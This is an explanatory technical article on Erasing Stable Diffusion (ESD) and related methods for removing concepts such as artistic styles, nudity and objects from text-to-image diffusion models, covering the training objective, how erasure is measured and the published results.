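# Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD) and related self-distillation methods for removing concepts from image generators

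## How text-to-image diffusion models work and how erasure is measured

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen object, artistic style or kind of content, such as nudity. Much of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model from Stability AI whose code and weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method, Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD). ESD needs only the name of the unwanted concept and no new images, because the original model supplies the training targets.

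### From noise to an image

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, which it learns to do by training on images with added noise. Early models worked directly on pixels, which made them slow and meant they needed a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design that works on compressed images instead. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a small array of numbers, the latent z, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent for a 512 × 512 image is four 64 × 64 grids of numbers, which contain 48 times fewer values than the original pixels.

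Each training step takes an image with its caption, encodes the image as z, and picks a random timestep t between 1 and T. The timestep fixes how much random noise ε to mix in, and the result is a noisy latent z_t. The network then estimates the noise from z_t, t and the encoded caption c. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the average squared error small:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

The estimate ε_θ is the noise prediction, and it is the quantity that ESD and its relatives change.

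Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampler subtracts part of it. After about 25 to 50 steps, the decoder converts the final latent into pixels.

Stable Diffusion has a text encoder and a U-Net in addition to the decoder. The text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). It comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The U-Net predicts the noise. It processes the latent at successively coarser resolutions and then returns to the original resolution.

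The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes three sets of vectors with learned matrices: queries Q from the partly denoised image, and keys K and values V from the text. It combines them as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. For every location in the image, the layer compares the query with the key of each token. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one, and the output is the correspondingly weighted mix of values. A region that is turning into a car thus draws mostly on the value vector for "car". Changing the key and value matrices changes what a word contributes to the picture.

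Other layers also carry visual knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car images made from different prompts, cross-attention's contribution to the car's features depended on whether the prompt contained "car", while self-attention, in which parts of the image draw on one another, contributed either way. An edit confined to cross-attention therefore acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, whereas an edit to the remaining layers can also affect the concept when the prompt does not name it.

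### Classifier-free guidance

A model trained as above tends to follow its prompt only loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition with an empty one at random, so that a single network learned to make both a conditional prediction (with the prompt) and an unconditional prediction (with an empty prompt). The sampler computes both at every step and combines them:

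ε̃ = ε(uncond) + α[ε(cond) − ε(uncond)]

The first term is the model's noise prediction without the prompt. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and α scales that difference. At α = 0 the prompt has no effect, at α = 1 the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction, and above 1 it amplifies the difference. For example, if the unconditional prediction for one number in the latent is 0.20 and the conditional prediction is 0.30, then with α = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the sampler uses 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.95. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as (1 + w)ε(cond) − wε(uncond), so α equals 1 + w.

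Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to an older technique that steered generation with a separate image classifier. If both predictions were exact, the bracketed term would point, up to scale and sign, along the gradient of log p(c|z_t), the direction that makes the noisy image look more like what the prompt describes. A real network only approximates this, and Ho and Salimans note that the bracketed term need not be the gradient of any classifier. Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less.

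Negative guidance uses the same arithmetic to steer an image away from an unwanted concept. It computes the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the concept as a prompt, then subtracts that difference. A sampler can do this for every image, or the network can be trained once to predict the result directly, as in ESD.

### Teacher, student and self-distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier, averaged or differently prompted version of the student. For a diffusion model, these outputs are noise predictions. The student receives a noisy latent and the name of the concept, the teacher supplies a target for the same latent, and training reduces the squared difference between the student's prediction and the target. Because the model can generate the latents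 itself, the procedure needs no photographs or artworks.

The teacher's weights can be frozen or averaged during training. A frozen teacher keeps its original weights. An averaged teacher follows the student slowly, and after each step its weights become mθ* + (1 − m)θ, where θ* is the teacher's weights, θ is the student's, and m is a number just below 1. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, chose an averaged teacher to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of unrelated abilities during further training. They describe ESD as a student that follows an unmodified teacher.

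### Why researchers turned to erasure

In 2022 and 2023, developers had three ways besides erasure to keep unwanted content out of an open model. The first was to filter the training data and retrain, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues put that effort at 150,000 GPU-hours, citing the model card of version 1.4. On a standard set of prompts, they still counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. The second was to filter finished images. The filter bundled with Stable Diffusion compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of 20 sensitive concepts, according to *UnsafeBench* (2024), but anyone running the public code can switch it off. The third was negative guidance during sampling. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues presented a method (SLD) that makes an extra noise prediction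 for a text listing unsafe content and subtracts its influence wherever the image seems to be moving toward that content. At its strongest setting, SLD cut the share of images that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate from 39% to 9%. But it does not change the weights, so a user can recover the original model by sampling without it. Erasure was meant to change the weights themselves, with a small fraction of the computation needed for retraining.

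The main alternative to training a student is closed-form editing, which solves an equation for new cross-attention weights. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, UCE. Its new weights make the erased concept's text produce the keys and values of another text (for nudity, the empty prompt), while keeping those of chosen other concepts nearly fixed. RECE, from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), starts from a UCE edit, computes the text embedding that would still bring the concept back, erases that too, and repeats. The whole process takes about three seconds.

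### Counting nudity

Tests of nudity erasure mostly use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released alongside SLD. They searched Lexica, an online collection of images made with Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords and phrases, and took the prompts behind up to 250 top results for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Only 1.5% of them have toxic wording, so I2P largely tests whether a model produces objectionable images without being explicitly prompted to.

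Researchers usually generate one image per prompt and run NudeNet, a detector that locates body parts and gives each a confidence score. Published totals are often not comparable. The figure of 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 counts images, while Gong and colleagues counted body parts detected with confidence above 0.6 and got 646 for the same model. Feet, bellies and armpits made up 342 of those 646 detections and 88 of the 121 that remained after ESD, so a large total can include little that a viewer would call nudity.

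Later papers use different rules for counting exposed body parts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and counts nine kinds, including feet. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts only four. These differences don't affect comparisons within one table, but they usually make comparisons across papers unreliable.

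NudeNet also misses some nudity and flags some images that contain none. On real photographs, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a missed-detection rate of 21.06% and a false-detection rate of 0.11%. On generated images, false detections appear to be the larger problem. In a set of 118 cases described in *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36, while a stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none. The false detections were triggered by armour, male torsos and puppets, among other things. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.90% of one set of images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, while LlavaGuard, a safety classifier that judges the whole image, rated 11.50% of them unsafe. Part of that gap exists because the two tools define unsafe content differently, so the lower figure is not necessarily the correct one.

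Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, scored the same 1,500 images per model with NudeNet and with an unrelated whole-image classifier. NudeNet flagged 88.2% of images from the original model, 16.4% from UCE and 9.8% from ESD, while the classifier flagged 44.3%, 20.2% and 3.5%. A third detector gave much higher rates. Agreement on individual images was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but all three detectors ranked the erasure methods in the same order. A single detector's ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than its percentages, at least where the gaps are wide.

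### Recognising objects and styles

For objects, researchers generate images of the erased class and measure how often it is the top prediction of a pretrained classifier, typically a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Low accuracy on the erased class indicates erasure, and high accuracy on other classes indicates that the model can still generate them. These scores need to be compared with the original model's, which may already be low. In the ESD experiments, the classifier recognised only 15.6% of the original model's cassette players, so there was little to erase by this measure. The classifier can also fail to recognise a mostly intact object because one distinctive detail is missing.

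Criteria for styles can be looser. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an artist as present if the name is among a style classifier's top ten predictions. Many concepts have no dedicated classifier, and *GEM* (2026) instead asks Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a yes-or-no question.

### Checking what survives

Researchers also test whether the model can still generate ordinary images, because a model that produced a grey rectangle for every prompt would get a perfect score for removing the concept. They generate images from ordinary captions, usually 30,000 from the COCO photo dataset, and compute two scores. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its caption by comparing their CLIP embeddings. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of two sets of images encoded by an image-recognition network,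 and a lower value means the sets are more alike.

FID depends heavily on the reference set. ESD scored 13.68 against real photographs in its own paper and 3.73 in tests by Gong and colleagues, who used images from the unedited model as the reference. The first score measures realism, while the second measures how far the edit moved the model. Scores also vary between papers that use the same kind of reference. Gandikota and colleagues measured 18.71 for SLD's medium setting, while the SLD paper had reported 16.90. FID also doesn't match people's preferences very closely. SLD's strongest setting raised FID from 14.43 to 18.76, but participants in a user study judged its images at least as good as the original model's about 64% of the time.

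The CLIP score is even less sensitive. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 50 artists with UCE, it fell only from 31.32 to 31.22. LPIPS, which measures the visible difference between two images made from the same prompt and starting noise, rose from 0.05 with one artist erased to 0.22 with 50. The images had changed but still matched their captions. Averages over everyday captions can also hide damage to a few concepts closely related to the erased one.

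### Attack success rate

The measures so far use prompts that people might write. Attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to bring back the erased concept in which a detector finds it in the output. These attempts most often use adversarial prompts, whose wording or encoding an algorithm has optimised for that purpose. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), models edited with ESD reproduced the erased concept in 26.5% of images under ordinary prompts and in 66.7% under adversarial ones.

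A detector decides what counts as a success, so its errors affect the attack success rate. The rate also depends on the attack, and a low one shows only that one kind of attack usually failed. The wording of ordinary prompts can matter just as much. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of five erasure methods, found that they struggled with prompts that refer to a concept indirectly. In Zhu's tests, by contrast, SLD did worse on direct requests. NudeNet flagged 14.1% of its images on the sexual-content prompts of I2P, and 85.5% when the prompts asked for nudity outright.

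## Erasing Stable Diffusion: the training objective

ESD's training target comes from a description of what the edited model should generate. Gandikota and colleagues write that description as a probability distribution over images:

P_θ(x) ∝ P*(x) / P*(c|x)^η

P* is the original model and P_θ is the edited one. P*(x) is the probability that the original model generates image x, and P*(c|x) is the probability, under the same model, that the concept c describes x. The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side must be rescaled for the probabilities to sum to one.

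Suppose a model generates only two images, each half of the time. The first shows a car with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. At η = 1, the formula gives 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the first image and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the second. After rescaling these values to sum to 1, the first image appears 10% of the time. Its share falls to about 0.14% at η = 3 and stays at 50% at η = 0.

The formula builds on earlier work on combining concepts. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) defined a NOT operator that divides by the probability of an unwanted concept. They always paired it with a wanted concept, because negation alone can be ill-defined. The negation of "dark", for example, could be "bright" or random noise. ESD's formula has no wanted concept, so it specifies what to move away from but not what should appear instead.

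### From probabilities to noise predictions

Stable Diffusion has no component that outputs P*(c|x). Bayes' rule expresses it through distributions that the model does represent:

P*(c|x) = P*(x|c) P(c) / P*(x)

Substituting this into the goal and taking logarithms gives

log P_θ(x) = log P*(x) − η[log P*(x|c) − log P*(x)] + constant

The constant collects log P(c) and the rescaling factor. Neither depends on the image, so both disappear from the gradient with respect to x:

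∇ log P_θ(x) = ∇ log P*(x) − η[∇ log P*(x|c) − ∇ log P*(x)]

The gradient of a log-probability, known as the score, is the direction in which a small change to the image makes it more probable. The bracketed term points towards the concept, and the minus sign reverses that direction.

A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of the score in different units. Ho and Salimans give the relation as ε ≈ −σ∇ log p, where σ is the amount of noise in the image. The sign is negative because noise leads away from probable images. Multiplying every term by −σ turns the difference of scores into a difference of noise predictions:

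target = ε*(x, t) − η[ε*(x, c, t) − ε*(x, t)]

Here x is a partly denoised latent at timestep t, ε*(x, t) is the frozen teacher's unconditional prediction, and ε*(x, c, t) is its prediction with the concept's name as the prompt. This is the classifier-free guidance formula with α = −η.

The target equals the unconditional prediction only when η = 0, or where the concept's name makes no difference to the teacher's prediction and there is nothing to erase. At η = 1, the default used by Gandikota and colleagues, the target is as far from the unconditional prediction as the conditional prediction is, but in the opposite direction. Later papers often blur this distinction. *EMMA*, for example, describes ESD as remapping a concept to blank tokens, which fits η = 0 but not η = 1.

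This works only if the bracketed difference captures the concept and little else. To check this, Gandikota and colleagues computed the difference for several prompts at the tenth of 50 sampling steps, multiplied it by ten and passed it through the decoder. The pictures showed recognisable patterns of the styles and attributes in the prompts.

### Where the derivation is approximate

The target is derived for finished images but applied to noisy ones, and this step is inexact. To sample correctly from the desired distribution, a diffusion model would need the scores obtained by forming that distribution first and then adding noise. ESD's formula adds noise to each of the original distributions separately and then combines their scores. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) showed that for a product of distributions, these two orders give different scores at every noise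 level above zero, and that ordinary sampling with the combined scores produces incorrect samples. Dividing one distribution by another causes the same mismatch.

Ordinary guidance has this problem too. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that neither of two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, generates the distribution p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ) often associated with guidance of strength γ. Setting γ = −η gives ESD's desired distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, showed that in a simplified model, guided sampling exaggerates the features that set the condition apart and concentrates the samples around the one image that the sampler reaches from an all-zero starting point. Their theorem covers only positive guidance strengths, so it does not predict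 the output of a model trained to move away from a concept.

The desired distribution may also fail to exist. Suppose each image were a single number, all images followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and images of the concept followed one with mean 0 and variance 0.4. At η = 1, the formula is proportional to e^(0.25x²), which grows without limit as x moves away from 0, so no rescaling can make it sum to one. *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (2023) proves that infinitely many pairs of distributions cause this failure when one negates the other. Real pixel values are bounded, so the total stays finite, but the formula still gives the largest boost to whatever looks least like the concept. An image with a 0.01% chance of showing a car gets ten times the boost of one with a 0.1% chance, although neither plausibly contains a car.

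Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, trace this problem to the constant guidance strength. Positive guidance rightly pushes harder when an image is far from the desired concept, but with the sign reversed, the same formula pushes hardest on images unrelated to the unwanted concept. They propose P(x)(1 − P(c|x)) as the target distribution, which always exists. This gives the same formula as before, with the strength multiplied by P(c|x)/(1 − P(c|x)). The multiplier is 9 when the concept is 90% likely to be present and about 0.01 when it is 1% likely. In one-dimensional tests, their rule recovered the right distribution while constant negative guidance failed completely, though they caution that the failure need not be as severe in high dimensions.

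*TILDE* (2026) defines a separate target distribution for each prompt. The target is the distribution closest to the original model's output that keeps the expected evidence of the concept below a set limit. Images without the concept keep the same probabilities relative to one another, which ESD's formula does not guarantee.

ESD can still be trained, because the target is a finite array of numbers for any latent, whether or not a matching distribution exists. But the derivation only motivates the target and does not establish which images a model trained on it will produce.

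### One training step

Training begins with two copies of the original model, the frozen teacher and the student. Each step has four parts:

1. The student generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. It starts from random noise and stops at a randomly chosen timestep t, which yields the latent x_t.
2. The teacher predicts the noise in x_t twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
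3. The formula above combines these two predictions into a target.
4. The student predicts the noise in x_t with the concept's name as the prompt, and the optimiser adjusts the student's weights to bring this prediction closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues write the objective as an assignment, with the student's prediction on the left of an arrow and the target on the right. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes it out as a squared error:

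L = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − (ε*(x_t, t) − η[ε*(x_t, c, t) − ε*(x_t, t)])‖²

E is the average over latents and timesteps. The gradient flows only through the student's prediction in part 4. Training treats the latent from part 1 as a fixed input, so it does not have to backpropagate through the whole chain of denoising steps.

Gandikota and colleagues train for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 1, so the student learns from 1,000 latents. They use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 1e-5. Producing the latents takes most of the computation. With the default 50-step sampling schedule and a random stopping point, the student runs about 25 denoising steps per latent, and guidance requires two predictions per step. Each latent therefore takes about 50 predictions to produce, compared with the three that parts 2 and 4 need.

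The student, rather than the teacher, generates the latents used in training, so their content changes as the student is trained. At first the two models are identical, and the latents show the concept clearly. As erasure takes hold, prompting the student with the concept's name produces latents that contain less of the concept. This helps because the teacher's corrections apply to the partly denoised images that the student now produces from such prompts. However, later training may include few latents in which the concept is already visible.

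The loss can be computed without generated latents. To erase a single artwork, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, Gandikota and colleagues added noise to the picture and used the result as x_t, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

### A worked example

Consider just two numbers from a noise prediction. The teacher's unconditional prediction is u = (0.2, 0.1), and its prediction with the concept's name is (0.6, −0.3). The difference the name makes is d = (0.4, −0.4), and the target is u − ηd:

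- η = 0: (0.2, 0.1)
- η = 1: (0.2 − 0.4, 0.1 + 0.4) = (−0.2, 0.5)
- η = 3: (0.2 − 1.2, 0.1 + 1.2) = (−1.0, 1.3)

Users normally sample with classifier-free guidance, which changes the result again. Assume that the student matches its target exactly and that its unconditional prediction is still u. Guidance of strength α then gives

u + α[(u − ηd) − u] = u − αηd

The original model would have used u + αd, so the student's push has the opposite sign and η times the size. With α = 7.5 the numbers are:

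| Model | Prediction with the concept's name | Prediction after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, −0.3) | (3.2, −2.9) |
| Student, η = 0 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Student, η = 1 | (−0.2, 0.5) | (−2.8, 3.1) |
| Student, η = 3 | (−1.0, 1.3) | (−8.8, 9.1) |

At η = 0 the student ignores the prompt. Its conditional and unconditional predictions are the same, so guidance has nothing to amplify, and the concept's name produces whatever the model would draw with no prompt at all. At η = 1 or 3, the name actively steers the image away from the concept, and a higher α steers it further. (Real differences are usually much smaller relative to the predictions than in this example, so the guided values are less extreme.)

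The strength of erasure thus depends partly on a setting the user chooses. Kim and colleagues objected to ESD for this reason, arguing that a model trained on a target with guidance built in may be heavily influenced by guidance. Raising η strengthens erasure, but in Gandikota and colleagues' experiments it also did more damage to unrelated objects.

The assumption about the unconditional prediction matters because the same weights produce both the conditional and unconditional predictions, so training one can move the other. In the extreme case, the unconditional prediction also moves to u − ηd, the two predictions become equal, and the sampler uses u − ηd for any α. For η = 1 that is (−0.2, 0.5), a much weaker push than the (−2.8, 3.1) in the table. In a real student, the unconditional prediction probably shifts by something between 0 and −ηd, depending on which weights the optimiser is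 allowed to change.

### ESD-x and ESD-u

Gandikota and colleagues train only part of the U-Net, chosen to suit the concept. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the other layers, including self-attention. A number after the name gives the strength η, so ESD-u-3 uses η = 3, and a name without a number means η = 1.

The "u" in ESD-u stands for "unconditional" and refers to the layers that do not read the prompt directly, not to training the unconditional prediction. Both variants minimise the same loss, and both prompt the student with the concept's name. ESD-u can still respond to the name because the frozen cross-attention layers pass information about the prompt to the layers around them. In Gandikota and colleagues' code, ESD-u also freezes the final output layer and the layers that encode the timestep.

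Gandikota and colleagues chose ESD-x for artistic styles. An artist who wants their style removed has no claim on the styles of others, so the edit should act when a prompt names that artist and otherwise change as little as possible. Editing cross-attention comes closest to this. When they erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed aspects of it from images in the style of many other artists, while ESD-x removed it mainly when the prompt named Van Gogh.

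A model can generate nudity from a prompt that does not mention it, so a narrow edit is a weakness here. Gandikota and colleagues therefore chose ESD-u for nudity, because its effect depends less on the wording of the prompt. They also used it for whole classes of objects. Results on I2P's sexual-content prompts support the choice for nudity. With η = 3 for both edits, a pair of automatic classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images, 23% of the ESD-x model's and 12% of the ESD-u model's.

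Neither variant guarantees how far its effect extends. ESD-x changes matrices that every prompt passes through, so it can alter images unrelated to the concept. ESD-u affects prompts that do not name the concept only because the model processes them with the same weights as the prompt that does. The loss has no term that measures or rewards these effects on other prompts.

### What the loss leaves untrained

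The derivation concerns P_θ(x), the distribution of everything the model generates. The loss trains only ε_θ(x_t, c, t), the prediction made when the prompt is the concept's name. In terms of probabilities, what it trains towards is

P_θ(x|c) ∝ P*(x) / P*(c|x)^η

The right-hand side is the same as in the original goal, but the left-hand side now covers only the images for one prompt instead of all images.

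Following the derivation literally would mean training the student's unconditional prediction towards the target, since that prediction corresponds to P_θ(x). Training only that prediction, however, would strengthen the concept under classifier-free guidance. In the worked example with η = 1 and α = 7.5, the unconditional prediction would become (−0.2, 0.5), while the prediction for the concept's name stayed at (0.6, −0.3). The gap between them would double, and because guidance amplifies this gap, the sampler would use (5.8, −5.5) instead of the original (3.2, −2.9). The model would move towards the concept almost twice as strongly as before. Training the conditional prediction avoids this, but the objective is much narrower.

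That objective provides no training signal for three things. The first is the unconditional prediction, one of the two predictions combined in every guided sampling step. The second is the prediction for any other prompt, including synonyms, descriptions that avoid the name, and longer sentences that contain it. The third is the prediction on latents from other sources, such as a photograph that a user wants to edit. The model's behaviour in all three cases depends on how well the changes to shared weights generalise, which training does not measure.

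*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) states as a formal proposition that suppressing a concept on a restricted set of prompts does not imply that the model has lost it altogether. This is nearly a matter of logic, since constraining some conditional distributions leaves the others free. Only experiments can show whether the concept survives in a particular model.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, ran one such experiment with image editing. They erased well-known characters such as Pikachu and Mickey Mouse, then gave the resulting models pictures of those characters with instructions such as adding sunglasses. The instructions did not name the character, so they did not trigger the trained response. Each result was scored by its CLIP similarity to the character's name, with a lower score meaning more thorough removal. ESD lowered the score from 0.301 to 0.227 when the prompt named the character,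 but only from 0.308 to 0.306 when the editing tool LEDITS++ altered an existing picture.

Their remedy, ACE, keeps the ESD loss and adds one for the unconditional prediction, with the sign reversed:

ε_θ(x, t) → ε*(x, t) + η_u[ε*(x, c, t) − ε*(x, t)]

This trains the unconditional prediction towards the concept because guidance subtracts that prediction. The guided prediction equals α times the conditional prediction minus (α − 1) times the unconditional one. Adding η_u·d to the unconditional prediction therefore subtracts (α − 1)η_u·d from the guided prediction, even if the prompt never mentions the concept. With α = 7.5 and η_u = 1, this shifts the guided prediction by 6.5d away from the concept. At α = 1, the unconditional prediction has no weight, so this protection disappears.

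In the editing test, the ESD loss alone gave a score of 0.301 when trained in the same setup as ACE. Adding the unconditional loss lowered the score to 0.285, and the full ACE method reached 0.274, so training the previously untrained unconditional prediction accounts for a good part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the concept becomes more likely to appear in images generated from the unconditional prediction.

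ACE also includes a loss that keeps the student's predictions for related concepts close to the original model's. ESD has no comparable loss, so only the short training run, the low learning rate and the choice of layers limit how far the rest of the model drifts.

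## What the 2023 experiments on Erasing Stable Diffusion found

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on artistic styles, nudity and objects, always starting from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased styles with ESD-x and nudity and objects with ESD-u, at η = 1 unless stated otherwise. They mainly compared ESD with SLD, which steers the original model during sampling. For styles, they also tried a negative prompt, which puts the artist's name where classifier-free guidance normally uses an empty prompt, so that the sampler moves away from that artist.

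### Artistic styles

The main style experiment covered the artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen participants gave about 170 ratings each. For each rating, a participant saw five real works by one artist and then one more image, and scored from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The extra image could be another real work, a work by a human artist with a similar style, or an image generated from a prompt such as "Art by [artist]".

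| Source of the image | Average rating | Average rating after erasing a different artist |
|---|---|---|
| The artist | 3.85 ± 0.15 | – |
| Similar human artist | 3.16 ± 0.18 | – |
| Original model | 3.21 ± 0.15 | – |
| ESD-x | 1.12 ± 0.06 | 2.92 ± 0.18 |
| SLD | 2.00 ± 0.14 | 2.50 ± 0.16 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 ± 0.16 | 2.44 ± 0.15 |

The ± values are 95% intervals. In the last three rows, the middle column gives the rating after the artist named in the prompt was removed.

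Participants were unsure even about the artist's real works, which scored only 3.85. The original model's imitations scored about the same as works by a similar human artist. ESD-x images scored near the bottom of the scale, well below those made with SLD or the negative prompt. They looked much less like the artist's work than the similar artist's works did, which fits a training target that steers the model away from the artist's name. But participants judged only whether the same artist had made the image, so a low rating could also reflect some other flaw in the image.

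The last column measures interference, or damage to concepts the edit was meant to leave alone. For example, after Tyler Edlin's style is erased, prompts for Thomas Kinkade should still produce convincing images in Kinkade's style. With ESD-x, the average rating for the other artists was 2.92, compared with 3.21 for the original model, and the two intervals overlap slightly. The other two methods caused more interference.

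ESD-x looked less selective in an automatic comparison. Gandikota and colleagues added five famous painters, including Rembrandt and Picasso, and used LPIPS to compare images from before and after each edit. Over the ten erasures, the average distance was about 0.38 for the erased style and 0.21, a little over half as much, for unrelated styles. The difference was largest for *Ajin* (0.46 and 0.15) and smallest for Caravaggio (0.31 and 0.21). The two results are compatible because LPIPS also measures changes in composition or detail that leave a style recognisable.

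### Nudity

To erase nudity, Gandikota and colleagues trained the model with the prompt "nudity". They then generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts, using the dataset's random seeds and a guidance strength of 7.5, and used NudeNet to detect nine kinds of exposed body part. The number of images with at least one exposed part fell 83%, from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417 such images.

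NudeNet often falsely detected male genitalia, so Gandikota and colleagues checked that category by hand. They found that ESD and SLD had both removed it completely, while Stable Diffusion 2.0 had removed 60% of it.

Later counts of body parts mostly show a similar drop. *RealEra* (2024) lists 743 detections for the original model and 123 for ESD-u, also a reduction of 83%. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) gives the same totals as Gong and colleagues, a reduction of 81%. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports a smaller reduction for ESD of 62%, from 209 detections to 80. It counts only six explicit categories and uses a stricter confidence threshold of 0.75.

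Leaving out feet, bellies and armpits does not explain the difference. In *RealEra*, the total for breasts, buttocks and genitalia alone falls from 362 to 42, a reduction of 88%. The difference could come from the threshold, the detector version or the training of the ESD model. False detections may also contribute, since 29 of the 80 remaining detections were of male genitalia.

Kumar and colleagues counted more than twice as many body parts for ESD-x as for ESD-u, and so did *RealEra*. These results support the choice of ESD-u for removing nudity, although Kim and colleagues found the reverse on other prompts.

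#### Comparison with Safe Latent Diffusion

Whether ESD removes nudity better than SLD depends on the measure. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD removed more across the NudeNet categories. They also ran a test, closer to the one in the SLD paper, that counts an image as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for disturbing content in general, flags it. On I2P's sexual-content prompts, the two classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images and 16% of those from ESD-u, compared with 14% for SLD at its medium setting and 6% at its strongest. With η = 10, ESD-u's rate was 8%, still above that of SLD's strongest setting. The paper's abstract describes the two methods as performing on par, which is a fair summary of these mixed results.

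Erasing "nudity" also lowered the share of images flagged on other kinds of prompts, from 40% to 25% for hate and from 43% to 37% for violence. Part of this drop may come from the test, because an image made from a violence prompt can be flagged for nudity. Gandikota and colleagues also trained a model to erase SLD's whole list of unsafe content, which includes hate, weapons and bodily fluids. On shocking content, the flagged share was 52% for the original model, 41% after erasing "nudity" and 16% after erasing the list. On sexual content, the model trained on the list did slightly worse than the "nudity" model, with 17% flagged.

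#### Effects on ordinary images

To check that the model could still draw ordinary scenes, Gandikota and colleagues generated images from 30,000 COCO captions:

| Model | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.50 | 0.1592 |
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 13.68 | 0.1585 |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 17.27 | 0.1586 |
| SLD, medium | 16.90 | 0.1594 |
| SLD, strongest | 18.76 | 0.1583 |

The FID values for SLD come from the SLD paper. Gandikota and colleagues got worse values when they ran SLD themselves (25.29 at the strongest setting), and using those would have made ESD look even better.

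At η = 1, erasure slightly improved FID. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this is because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that avoids nudity matches it more closely. The improvement is too small to rely on. Kumar and colleagues tested ESD with about 3,000 captions and found that its FID was slightly worse than the original model's, at 40.73 compared with 37.35. The CLIP scores are not very informative here because they barely differ between models, and the real COCO photographs scored lower than every model, at 0.1561.

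### Objects

The object experiment used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased. They then generated 500 images per class with each of these models and the original, using the prompt "an image of a [class name]", and used a ResNet-50 classifier to identify the main object in each image. On average, the classifier recognised the erased class in 78.2% of its images before the edit and 12.6% after it, while accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. The table lists the classes by how much each remained recognisable after erasure.

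| Erased class | Recognised after erasure (%) | Recognised before (%) | Loss on the other nine classes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 54.2 | 73.8 | 7.1 |
| Parachute | 23.8 | 98.0 | 10.6 |
| Garbage truck | 10.4 | 85.4 | 25.9 |
| Tench | 9.6 | 78.4 | 11.6 |
| Gas pump | 8.6 | 75.4 | 12.0 |
| English springer | 6.2 | 92.5 | 14.0 |
| Chain saw | 6.0 | 66.0 | 11.4 |
| Golf ball | 5.8 | 97.4 | 10.5 |
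| Cassette player | 0.6 | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| French horn | 0.4 | 99.6 | 26.4 |

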